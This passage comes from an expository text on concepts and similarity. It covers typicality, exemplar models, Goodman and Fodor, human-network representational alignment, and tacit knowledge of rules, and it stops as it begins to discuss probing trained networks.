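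### What makes an example typical

In *Family Resemblances*, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for family resemblances in six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They took 20 members of each, from the obvious to the doubtful. The vehicles, for example, ranged from a car to an elevator. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes, such as "you ride on them". An attribute earned one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the total for all its attributes. Other people had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

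The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet no category had more than one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. The only attribute all the fruits shared was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people insist a category must have a common element, even when they can't name one, because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common.

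These results are only correlations, because researchers cannot change the features of fruit to test their effect. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories from strings of letters. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string shuffled so that the pattern was not obvious. No letter is in all six strings, but the middle two share more letters with the others than the end two do. Students learning to tell this kind of category from another made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the end ones. After practice, they still recognized the middle strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692) and rated them as better examples.

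Another experiment bears on why war is not a game. All the strings in a category overlapped equally with one another, but some also shared letters with the rival category. Students made 7.1 errors on strings that overlapped little with the rival category and 12.6 on those that overlapped most. So how well something fits a category depends on how well it fits others, and war may be a poor example of a game partly because it is such a good example of another category.

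None of this proves that everyday categories lack definitions. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know what makes a number odd. People can judge how typical something is of a category by resemblance while using a criterion to decide whether it belongs.

### Prototypes and stored examples

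Rosch and Mervis describe how categories are built but deliberately leave open what happens in people's minds. On a prototype theory, people store a summary of each category, something like an average fruit, and compare new items with it. On an exemplar theory, they store only the individual examples they have met, so their representation of birds is a collection of remembered birds. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes the best-known exemplar theory, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published in 1986.

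Nosofsky's model places every item in a similarity space, where items are points and nearness stands for resemblance. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $c$ sets how steeply similarity drops. The chance that someone assigns item $i$ to category A and not B is its summed similarity to the stored examples of A, divided by its summed similarity to all the stored examples:

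$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia}}{\sum_{a \in A} s_{ia} + \sum_{b \in B} s_{ib}}$$

Suppose a forager knows two mushrooms of kind A and two of kind B, and that mushrooms vary only in size and color. A new mushroom matches both A's in color but differs from them in size, by one unit and two units. It matches both B's in size but differs in color, by two units and three. If size and color count equally and $c = 1$, the summed similarity is $e^{-1} + e^{-2} \approx 0.50$ for A and $e^{-2} + e^{-3} \approx 0.19$ for B. The chance of answering A is 0.50 out of 0.69, or about 0.73. With $c = 3$ it would be about 0.95, because distant examples then count for much less.

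The classification also depends on how much each dimension counts. In the model, attention to a dimension stretches the space along it and shrinks the space along the others. Suppose the forager comes to count size three times as heavily as color, so the weights change from 1 each to 1.5 for size and 0.5 for color.

| Stored mushroom | Difference from the new one | Distance and similarity, equal weights | Distance and similarity, size weighted more |
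|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1 in size | 1; 0.37 | 1.5; 0.22 |
| Second A | 2 in size | 2; 0.14 | 3; 0.05 |
| First B | 2 in color | 2; 0.14 | 1; 0.37 |
| Second B | 3 in color | 3; 0.05 | 1.5; 0.22 |

The chance of answering A drops to about 0.32, so the forager will now usually say B, even though the mushroom and the remembered examples have not changed.

According to Nosofsky and Johansen, exemplar theories can explain why people are so good at classifying typical items, including ones they have never seen. The theories add up an item's similarity to the stored examples. An item in the middle of a category is fairly similar to many of them, while an unusual member may be highly similar only to itself. The findings about typicality therefore don't show that people store prototypes.

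Stored examples also preserve combinations of features that an average would lose. Small spoons are usually metal and big ones are often wooden, but the average spoon is medium-sized, part metal and part wood. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky points out that adding the differences along each dimension and taking the exponential of the negative sum is the same as multiplying the similarities on each dimension, since $e^{-(x+y)} = e^{-x}e^{-y}$. A bad mismatch on one dimension therefore makes the overall similarity small, however good the match on the others. A big metal spoon will not strongly resemble either the small metal ones or the big wooden ones.

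A person who classifies in this way has no explicit criterion, because they never consult a condition for being a mushroom of kind A. They aren't using a lookup table either, since they can classify a mushroom they have never seen. But the method works only when neighbors in the space tend to belong to the same class. On the seven-hour clock described earlier, 2 + 4 is right next to 2 + 3, but their answers differ (6 and 5). A system that relied on how close the numbers are would get such sums wrong, unless something first rearranged the space.

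### Goodman's objection

Goodman thought that philosophers asked far too much of similarity, which he called "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". In one argument, he counts the properties that two things share, treating membership in any collection as a property. In a universe of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two collections, the pair and the whole trio. In a universe of $n$ objects, any two belong together to $2^{n-2}$ collections, because each of the other objects can be included or left out. This number is the same for every pair, so by this count a teaspoon has as much in common with a volcano as with another teaspoon.

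Goodman agrees that most of these shared properties don't matter, but points out that which ones do depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and color of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about where the bags are going. Two bags of equal weight that are going to different cities are alike to the pilot but different to their owners. Saying that people classify things by resemblance therefore explains nothing until we specify the respects in which the things resemble each other.

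Context can change which things people judge to be similar. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A network given no context treats the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When the context was a picture of a deer, people chose the canoe. Born and colleagues added a component to several image networks that uses the context picture to reweight the space in which the networks compare images. This raised agreement with human choices by 8 or 9 percentage points over versions with a fixed weighting. The best network reached 68.7 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

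Born and colleagues inferred the odd-one-out judgments from a different task. Participants saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers then assumed that the two chosen pictures also resembled each other more than either resembled a rejected one. Some of the improvement may come from predicting which pictures resemble the central one.

Defenders of resemblance have a good answer to the counting argument, which is that no person or machine responds to every arbitrary collection of objects. Because of how human eyes respond to color, for instance, blue looks more like purple than like yellow, and inventing strange properties that blue shares with yellow doesn't change this. The respects that count for a particular classifier depend on how it works, and researchers can discover them by experiment. Nosofsky's model does not fix the weights in advance,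 but a psychologist can estimate them from some of a person's answers and use them to predict others. Kruschke built a network version of the model, called ALCOVE, that learns from its errors which dimensions are relevant to the task.

Goodman also argues that similarity becomes superfluous once we specify the respect in which things are similar. To say that two bags are alike in weighing 20 kilograms is just to say that both weigh 20 kilograms. This is true of single properties, but the forager's new mushroom need not share any one property with every mushroom of its kind. The model adds up graded differences, and no statement about a single shared property could replace that sum. Goodman is still right that much of the explanation comes from the weights, since a psychologist who chose new weights after every experiment could fit almost any result.

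### Fodor's pet fish

Even with the weights fixed, resemblance might explain how people sort things without explaining what it is to have a concept. Jerry Fodor argued in "There Are No Recognitional Concepts; Not Even RED" (1998) that being able to recognize instances of a concept is never even part of what it is to have that concept. He reasoned that anyone who has the concepts *pet* and *fish*, and knows how to combine them, can think about pet fish without further instruction. So whatever having the simple concepts consists in, together with knowing how to combine them, must be enough for having the complex one.

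Recognitional abilities do not combine the way concepts do. Someone may recognize typical pets, such as dogs and cats, and typical fish, such as trout and cod, without knowing what a typical pet fish looks like. Prototypes have the same problem. A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish but a rather odd pet and not a very typical fish, and averaging a dog and a trout would not produce anything that looks like a goldfish. Fodor concludes that having a concept cannot consist in having a recognitional ability or a prototype, because people understand endless new combinations of concepts without separate training for each.

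One reply is that people can recognize a pet fish in two steps, by seeing that it is a fish and seeing from the bowl and the tub of fish food that it is somebody's pet. This works only if they can also recognize fish that are far from typical. But requiring people to recognize every kind of fish on sight before they count as having the concept would be far too strict, because anyone who failed to see that a seahorse is a fish would lack the concept.

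Another reply is that "pet" may change how much weight people give to size and habitat when they judge fish, which picks out the goldfish. People may well do something like this, but to do it they have to know that a pet fish must live in somebody's house and that a cod would not fit in a fishbowl, and neither prototype includes that knowledge.

A third reply drops the claim that concepts depend on resemblance but keeps the claim that recognition does. A person's concept of a fish may be distinct from the procedure by which they usually spot fish, and only the concept needs to combine with other concepts. This seems the best position for a defender of resemblance, and the concession matters little here because Fodor's argument concerns having concepts. It does not rule out that people recognize trout by their resemblance to other trout. The reply also fits Millar's view that pigeons can sort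 pictures of trees without having the concept of a tree.

### How a network acquires a similarity space

A trained network has a similarity space whether or not anyone intended it to. Each layer encodes a picture as an activation vector, a list of numbers that can be read as coordinates, so every picture is a point and some points are closer together than others. (Budding uses this kind of nearness in arguing about tacit knowledge, and the philosopher Paul Churchland suggested that people learn moral categories as prototypes in such a space.) Before training, the arrangement of the points has little to do with what the pictures show. The last layer scores "cat" by adding up weighted numbers, and the score is accurate only if the earlier layers have put most cats on one side of a boundary and most other things on the other. Training to reduce errors therefore tends to move pictures with the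 same label closer together.

An invented example shows how the weighting of such a space can go wrong. Suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to green, scaly texture and one that responds to signs of an animal. It encodes a lizard as (3, 1), a fern as (3, 0) and a dog as (0, 2). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. This gives 9 for the lizard and the fern, 2 for the lizard and the dog, and 0 for the fern and the dog. The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. If we multiply the texture product by 0.2 and the animal product by 1.8 before adding them, the lizard scores 1.8 with the fern and 3.6 with the dog, and the fern becomes the odd one out.

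*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used image classifier that encoded lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background. This probably happened because its training only required it to tell categories apart. A picture labeled "iguana" teaches a network that an iguana is not a fern, but not whether it is more like a fern or a dog.

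The error is worse when a network relies on a shortcut feature, which accompanies the right answer in the training examples but has nothing to do with what makes something a member of the category. The standard historical example is a program for recognizing horses in photographs, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described in 2019 in "Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn". About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training collection carried a line of text naming their source. By tracing the program's scores back to individual pixels, the researchers found that it relied on this text. When they removed the text from a horse picture, the program no longer classified it as a horse, and when they pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the program classified that picture as a horse.

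The program was an older type, not a neural network, but nothing about how neural networks are trained prevents the same mistake. Training reduces errors on the examples, so if using a watermark reduces them, the weights will come to depend on it. Testing on pictures held out from training will not expose this shortcut if those pictures have watermarks too. Engineers need out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the training examples, like the car with the text pasted on.

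### Comparing people and models

Researchers can compare the whole similarity spaces of people and networks by giving both the same task, usually picking the odd one out of three pictures. The largest collection of human answers contains 4.7 million choices, made by 12,340 people, about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For a network, researchers find the two pictures whose activation vectors are most similar and count the third as its choice. No model could match every human answer, because people disagree with one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues put the highest achievable score on this collection at about 67 percent.

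The researchers also collected new human judgments, grouped by how fine a distinction each question required. Coarse questions show pictures of three broadly different kinds of thing, fine questions show three things of the same general kind, and boundary questions show two things from one category and one from another. The researchers scored the networks against the majority answer to each question.

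| Kind of question | Original networks | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original networks did best on boundary questions, which are closest to what many of them had learned to do. On coarse questions, the worst network did barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large models that handle both text and images, did about as well as the better image networks or slightly outperformed them. The retrained networks could beat the figure for people because a majority answer is easier to predict than one more person's answer.

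Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one network to fit the 4.7 million human answers. They used it to generate answers for ten million new sets of three pictures, then trained other networks on those answers. In the retrained networks, lizards moved closer to other animals and away from plants. These networks also did better at ordinary classification. With only one labeled example per category, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains suggest that the human way of weighing resemblances is useful, since they would be hard to explain if every way were equally good.

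Language models can take a version of the test in words. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two things was more like a third, using a set of 128 things such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They reconstructed a similarity space from each model's 35,000 answers and compared it with the human one. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in responding to requests, were clearly closer to people, while the number of weights in a model made little difference. But instruction tuning also makes a model better at answering questions. Since the researchers worked only from the answers, some models without instruction tuning may have had a similar space but been worse at the test.

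More recent results show that agreement between models and people varies a good deal with the material. *Aligned Machine* (2026) reports that models that encode both pictures and text agreed with people on 58.5 to 63.5 percent of comparisons between images, but only 51.5 to 56.1 percent of comparisons between an image and a text. They did worst on comparisons between texts, where some fell below 50 percent. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), which covers sarcasm and slang among other things, models matched people's ratings of sentences more closely than the pattern of similarities among the sentences. A model can apparently rate individual sentences much as people do and still differ from people in which sentences it treats as similar.

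The same thing can happen with choices between pictures. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier widely used in vision research. The similarities between pictures for people and for the network had an overall correlation of 0.55. The researchers accounted for the choices with 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each one concerned what things are, such as food, or how they look, such as round or green. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while far more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

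Some of the network's dimensions looked like people's but differed from them. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension that seemed to stand for animals, but the network's was low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and wire mesh. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network had picked the same odd one out using very different dimensions.

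## Tacit knowledge of a rule

Like people and VGG-16, two speakers of a language can reach the same answers in different ways. All their sentences may conform to a certain grammar that neither has read, even though quite different processes in their heads produce them. Linguists often say that such speakers have tacit knowledge of the grammar. Other writers use the phrase in other senses, and it is easy to mistake an argument about one sense for an argument about another.

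### Skills, conventions and grammar

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". His examples are skills, such as riding a bicycle, which a cyclist can do without being able to say how she keeps her balance. Much of what chick sexers do is also tacit in this sense.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi's idea conflates several things, and argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that we must separate somatic, relational and collective tacit knowledge. Somatic knowledge concerns what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Riding the bicycle through traffic also takes collective knowledge, including the conventions that road users in a particular society observe without stating them. Language is another example of collective knowledge. In a passage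 quoted in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that no individual decides what a language is, because it depends on "where the collective of language speakers takes it".

Relational knowledge is less mysterious, since people could write it down but haven't yet. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Groups that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential. A newcomer could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

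In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky explains how people speak by crediting them with unconscious knowledge of the rules of their grammar. Unlike cyclists, who know they can ride, ordinary speakers don't know that they have these rules. When a linguist states one, they usually don't recognize it as what they had been doing.

### Whether language models lack collective knowledge

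Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack collective tacit knowledge. Their main evidence is a survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor. The paper attacked the standard detector design, in which light travels through tubes with the air pumped out. One physicist said it was professionally done, with clear figures and well-explained equations. But the physicists recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people wrote for the journal and cited one another, and papers against relativity had long been out of date. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make these judgments mainly by talking to each other in small, closed groups. Language models learn from written text and don't take part in those conversations.

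Collins and Thorne also gave models a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door, which doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models that Collins and Thorne tried advised switching, while all ten people whose answers they analyzed pointed out that a survivor might prefer a goat.

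This is weak evidence for Collins and Thorne's argument about conversation. There is plenty of writing about how useless cars are without fuel, so the models failed to apply something in their training text. The people had also just heard the original problem and its solution explained, which would have made the apocalypse stand out as the change. Collins and Thorne rejected four other replies, including a bare yes and a bare no. They expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it.

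The survey is better evidence, but models may be able to learn collective knowledge from text, since people pick it up from what others do and much of what people do is recorded in writing. Collins's own standard example of collective knowledge is language, and models write fluently although nobody gave them a list of its conventions. Most of the physicists' reasons also draw on information that is on record, such as where an author has published and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might stumble on similar criteria in this way, but they object that a statistical test of relevance would exclude every radical new idea. Rejecting a paper because "I've never heard of the author" has the same defect, and one of the physicists admitted to the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

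In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can recover a skill from records of its use. They showed GPT-4o, a language model, how novice and expert tutors had responded to children's mistakes in mathematics lessons, and had it write out the steps behind the experts' responses. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then studied either these steps or three steps that earlier researchers had worked out by interviewing expert tutors, and wrote their own responses to children's mistakes. Those who studied the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores. GPT-4o also scored the responses, so the scores may have been biased towards its own advice, although experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 responses to check the scoring.

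These tutors left a written record, which physicists chatting over lunch usually don't. Collins and Thorne accept that a model with access to experts' speech could learn more of what experts know, but they add that it would still lack a physicist's apprenticeship, which gives general training in physics before the specialty. If so, models lack this knowledge because of what people have let them read and hear, and in what order, not because they could never acquire it.

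### Quine's challenge

Chomsky's use of the idea raises a different problem, which the philosopher W. V. Quine pressed in "Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory" (1970). Linguists can often write two grammars that allow the same sentences but divide them into parts differently. Someone who has learned one of them from a book is guided by that one. A speaker who has never seen either conforms to both equally well, so it is unclear what would make one of them, rather than the other, the grammar she tacitly knows.

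Observing more of what the speaker says won't settle which grammar she tracks, because Quine's grammars agree about every possible sentence. In contrast, the two rules that Budding's cat-and-dog network conformed to, one about ears and one about pupils, would classify a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils differently. (Rules that agree on all past cases and diverge later, like Saul Kripke's "plus" and "quus", raise a separate problem.) Any difference between tracking one of Quine's grammars and tracking the other has to lie in how the speaker produces and understands the sentences.

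### A language of one hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans used a very small language to answer Quine in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). It has ten names ("a", "b" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G" and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" refers to Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. So "Fa" means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

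*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), by the philosopher Tim Thornton, compares three theories of meaning for a language of 100 sentences, each made of one of ten predicates followed by one of ten names. The first theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence: "Fa" is true if John is bald, "Fb" is true if Harry is bald, and so on. The second has 21 axioms. Ten give the person each name refers to, ten give what each predicate applies to, and the last is a rule that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the person named. To get the meaning of "Fa", we look up "a" (John) and "F" (bald things) and apply the rule. The third theory has only 20 axioms because it builds the rule into the axioms for the predicates. Its axiom for "F", for example, makes "F" followed by any name true if the person named is bald.

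All three theories give the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker who understands the language conforms to them all. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows a theory if she has a separate disposition for each of its axioms. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, explains these dispositions as dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and adds that the right theory must match the causal structure of the brain states underlying them. Quine's question then becomes a factual one about how those states divide up. The theories differ in what they imply will happen when the speaker learns, forgets or changes something.

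| | 100 axioms, one per sentence | 21 axioms, with a rule of combination | 20 axioms, with the rule built into the predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences understood after hearing one sentence with a new name | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Separate losses needed to forget every sentence about John | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate changes needed if every sentence comes to mean its opposite | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose someone tells the speaker that "Fk" means that Kate is bald. If she understands sentences by their words, she can now understand "Gk" and the other eight sentences about Kate too. If she knows only a list of sentences, she has learned just one more. The difference is greater for a beginner. Ten well-chosen sentences contain all 20 words, so a beginner who can work out what each word contributes will understand the other 90 sentences without further teaching.

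Loss works the same way. If a brain injury destroyed a speaker's grasp of "a", she would stop understanding ten sentences at once and still understand the rest. A speaker with 100 separate entries could lose the same ten sentences only through ten separate losses, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if she lost exactly those ten.

Learning and loss distinguish the list from the other two theories, but do less to distinguish those two from each other. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal in "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory" (1987), used revision to do that. If speakers begin to use every sentence to deny what it used to assert, a speaker with a separate rule of combination can adapt by changing that one rule. A speaker whose rule is built into the predicates has to change all ten of them, and for a while she might use some in the new way and others in the old.

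Davies also showed that patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Each row and column has its own supply of nutrients. If the supply to the "a" row fails, the speaker forgets all and only the sentences about John, just as if she had lost an axiom for "a". But the nutrient supply has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. Davies hoped that patterns of revision would avoid this problem, because revision depends on the stored information. If this speaker learned from one sentence that "a" now names Jack, only one cell would change.

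Thornton doubts that revision is any more reliable, since someone may be able to invent an equally irrelevant mechanism that produces the right pattern of changes. Perhaps someone could, for example by connecting the cells so that a change to one spreads along its row, but the speaker would still look up each sentence in its own cell. Patterns of learning, loss and revision are evidence of how a speaker understands sentences, and they can mislead. Davies's answer to Quine depends on the underlying structure rather than on this evidence for it.

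Thornton reports Wright's further objection that a structure that reacts to the shape of the word "a" might produce all these patterns without representing anything about John. Alexander Miller replies that a theory is a theory of meaning if it has to deliver the right meanings for whole sentences. His reply supports calling it a theory of meaning, but it doesn't show that the speaker represents what the axioms state.

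### Davies's conditions

Davies later applied these ideas to neural networks, then usually called "connectionist" networks, in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990). He wanted a position between merely conforming to a rule and having the rule written down inside the network. Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". In the example, the network gets two sentences about the Eiffel Tower, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to", and one about the Brandenburg Gate.

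The condition of semantic description requires that the network's inputs and outputs represent something. The network easily meets this condition because its inputs and outputs are words. This also lets us state the pattern, which is that every sentence asking where the Eiffel Tower is gets the answer "Paris".

Causal systematicity, the most important condition, requires a single mechanism that handles all the cases that fit this pattern. A network could instead memorize each sentence with its answer, using a separate mechanism for each. The two networks might give identical answers, but altering their mechanisms would have different effects. Altering the shared mechanism would change the answers to both questions about the Eiffel Tower but not the answer about the Brandenburg Gate. In the memorizing network, altering one mechanism would change only one answer.

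A network is causally systematic only relative to a pattern. For example, a network might have one mechanism for all sentences about the Eiffel Tower and another for all sentences about the Sacré-Coeur, which is also in Paris. It would then be systematic relative to each monument, but not relative to the broader pattern of being in Paris.

The right sentences must also engage the right mechanism, and they do so through syntactic structure, in a sense unrelated to grammar. The condition requires the network's encodings of the sentences about the Eiffel Tower to share a property that causes the mechanism to respond. For example, one unit might be active for every such sentence and for no other.

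Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. In such a network, many units together encode each item, and the encoding varies with context. "Coffee" gets one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism, and without a common mechanism there is no tacit knowledge. This conclusion is harsh because it puts a network that answers new questions correctly in the same class as a lookup table.

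### Nearness and shared mechanisms

Budding replies that the encodings don't need to share an identical property. In a language model, the encodings of words with similar meanings lie near each other in a similarity space. She argues that this closeness allows the model to recognize similar inputs and guides them toward similar processing, which is all that Davies needed syntactic structure for. She credits this mainly to the embedding layer, the first layer, which turns words into lists of numbers. In most language models, however, that layer gives "coffee" the same list wherever it occurs, apart from any information about its position. The effects of context that worried Davies arise in later layers, so Budding's argument has to apply there as well.

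Nearness does not guarantee a shared mechanism, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a layer encodes each sentence by two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It encodes the two sentences about the Eiffel Tower as (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the sentence about the Brandenburg Gate as (−1, 0). The first two points are only 0.2 apart, and the third is about 2 away from both. Two networks now use these encodings to calculate a score for "Paris", and each answers "Berlin" if the score is zero:

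$$\text{Network 1: } \max(0, x) \qquad\qquad \text{Network 2: } \max(0, 10y) + \max(0, -10y)$$

Both networks give the two Eiffel Tower sentences a score of 1 and the Brandenburg Gate sentence a score of 0. Network 1 uses a single unit for both Eiffel Tower sentences, while Network 2 uses a separate unit for each. Switching off one of Network 2's units would make it place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin for one sentence but still in Paris for the other. The encodings are equally close together in both networks, but only Network 1 is causally systematic.

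Nearness does make a shared mechanism more likely if the weights are small. When an input moves, the total a unit computes from it can change by at most the distance moved times the overall size of the unit's weights. The weight in Network 1 is 1, so a step of 0.2 can change the total by at most 0.2. The weights in Network 2 have a size of 10, so the same step can change a total by as much as 2, which is enough to switch one unit off and the other on. Network 2 also does badly on new cases. A third sentence about the Eiffel Tower at (1, 0), halfway between the other two, scores zero, and the network answers "Berlin". Success on many new phrasings is therefore evidence against an arrangement like Network 2's, though a network could avoid such failures with more separate units.

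Two sentences can also share a mechanism without being near each other. If the two sentences were at (1, 5) and (1, −5), they would be 10 apart, and both would be closer to the Brandenburg Gate than to each other. Network 1 would still send them through the same unit and give them the same score, because it responds only to $x$, which is 1 for both.

This suggests a better reply to Davies than Budding's. The two encodings are different lists of numbers, but they share a property, the value of $x$, which makes the unit respond. In a real network, the property might be a weighted sum of thousands of numbers that is high for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Distributed encodings that change with context can therefore meet Davies's original condition, at least as Budding states it, so we don't need to weaken it. But the shared property must be one that the mechanism actually responds to.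 Being encoded in one of the ways that lead to "Paris" is too weak a property to count, since the sentences in Network 2 share it too.

Whether a particular language model has such mechanisms is therefore a separate, empirical question, as Budding largely accepts. She says it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, and relies on experiments in which researchers edit a fact inside a model and check whether its answers to paraphrased questions change too. In her doctoral thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), she adds criteria for judging such interventions and still calls the evidence convincing but preliminary.

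### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

A speaker or a network could meet all of Davies's conditions without knowing anything in the ordinary sense. In "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from the inner states that help produce them, which he called subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. People usually can't become conscious of these states, and the states don't combine freely with people's beliefs. Stich imagines someone who believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and whose own processing of English does use that rule. If this person believed it was a rule of English, they could conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the state that makes them speak in accordance with the rule doesn't lead them to that conclusion.

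Evans made a similar point with an example that Wright retells. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways. She may keep the food from her family, feed it to an enemy, or eat a little more each day to build up resistance. A rat that has been sick after eating the food can only avoid it, though we might casually say that the rat also believes it is poisonous. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is like the rat's state, because a speaker uses it only for speaking and understanding. In the passage that Thornton quotes, Evans describes this knowledge as "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

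Evans still kept the phrase "tacit knowledge", which Thornton thinks he should have dropped. Patterns of learning and loss may show which theory matches the structure in a speaker's head, but they don't give her any grasp of its axioms. She has no reasons for them and may lack the concepts to understand them. She does know what whole sentences mean. She can believe that "Fa" means that John is bald, act on it and tell someone else. For Thornton, the structure behind this ability "isn't any form of knowledge". He does accept another kind of tacit knowledge, which Thornton (2022), in *Tacit knowledge*, describes as practical knowledge that belongs to a particular situation and draws on the person's concepts. This is much closer to Polanyi's skills than to Chomsky's grammar. Budding cites Thornton and Neil Gascoigne's book *Tacit Knowledge* (2014) when she acknowledges that the word "knowledge"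 is controversial here, but she sets the dispute aside and keeps the word because Davies used it.

The argument from insulation works less well against Budding's own example. A person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can use this fact about the world to plan a trip or settle a bet, while an axiom about the predicate "F" has no such uses. If the state that makes a model answer "Paris" also affects the routes it recommends and the mistakes it corrects in a user's travel plans, then that state is not insulated as Evans's axioms are, though it still might not be a belief by Brandom's standard.

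Thornton seems to be right that a speaker's relation to rules of grammar should not be called knowledge. Evans's own comparison with the rat gives no reason to call the rat's state knowledge, and there is no better reason to call a speaker's relation to the axioms knowledge. But Davies's account does not need the word. A single mechanism for "a" would explain why an injured speaker loses all ten sentences about John together, whether or not she ever knew the axiom.

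## Evidence from inside trained networks

Experiments can test whether a network handles many cases through one mechanism, a question that goes back to a dispute of the 1980s. In "On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs" (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small network that took in the sounds of an English verb and produced the sounds of its past tense. After learning from 420 verbs, it got many new ones right, though it contained nothing resembling the rule "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland suggested that children might not have such a rule either. In "On Language and Connectionism" (1988), Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied that speakers do have the rule and can apply it to any verb, and that they remember exceptions such as "went" separately. They pointed out that the network gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". It also could not give "ring" and "wring"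 different past tenses, because it received only sounds.

Both sides argued mainly from the network's design and from what it got right and wrong. Researchers can now also examine and alter a network while it runs, and they have used this to study how networks handle grammar, arithmetic and facts about the world.

### Probing and intervention

To test whether a layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, researchers run thousands of sentences through the network and record the layer's activation vector $h$ for each one. Then they train a small classifier, called a probe, to sort the vectors into singular and plural. The simplest kind of probe uses weights $w$ and a constant $b$, chosen during training to make $w \cdot h + b$ positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the layer contains information about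 grammatical number.

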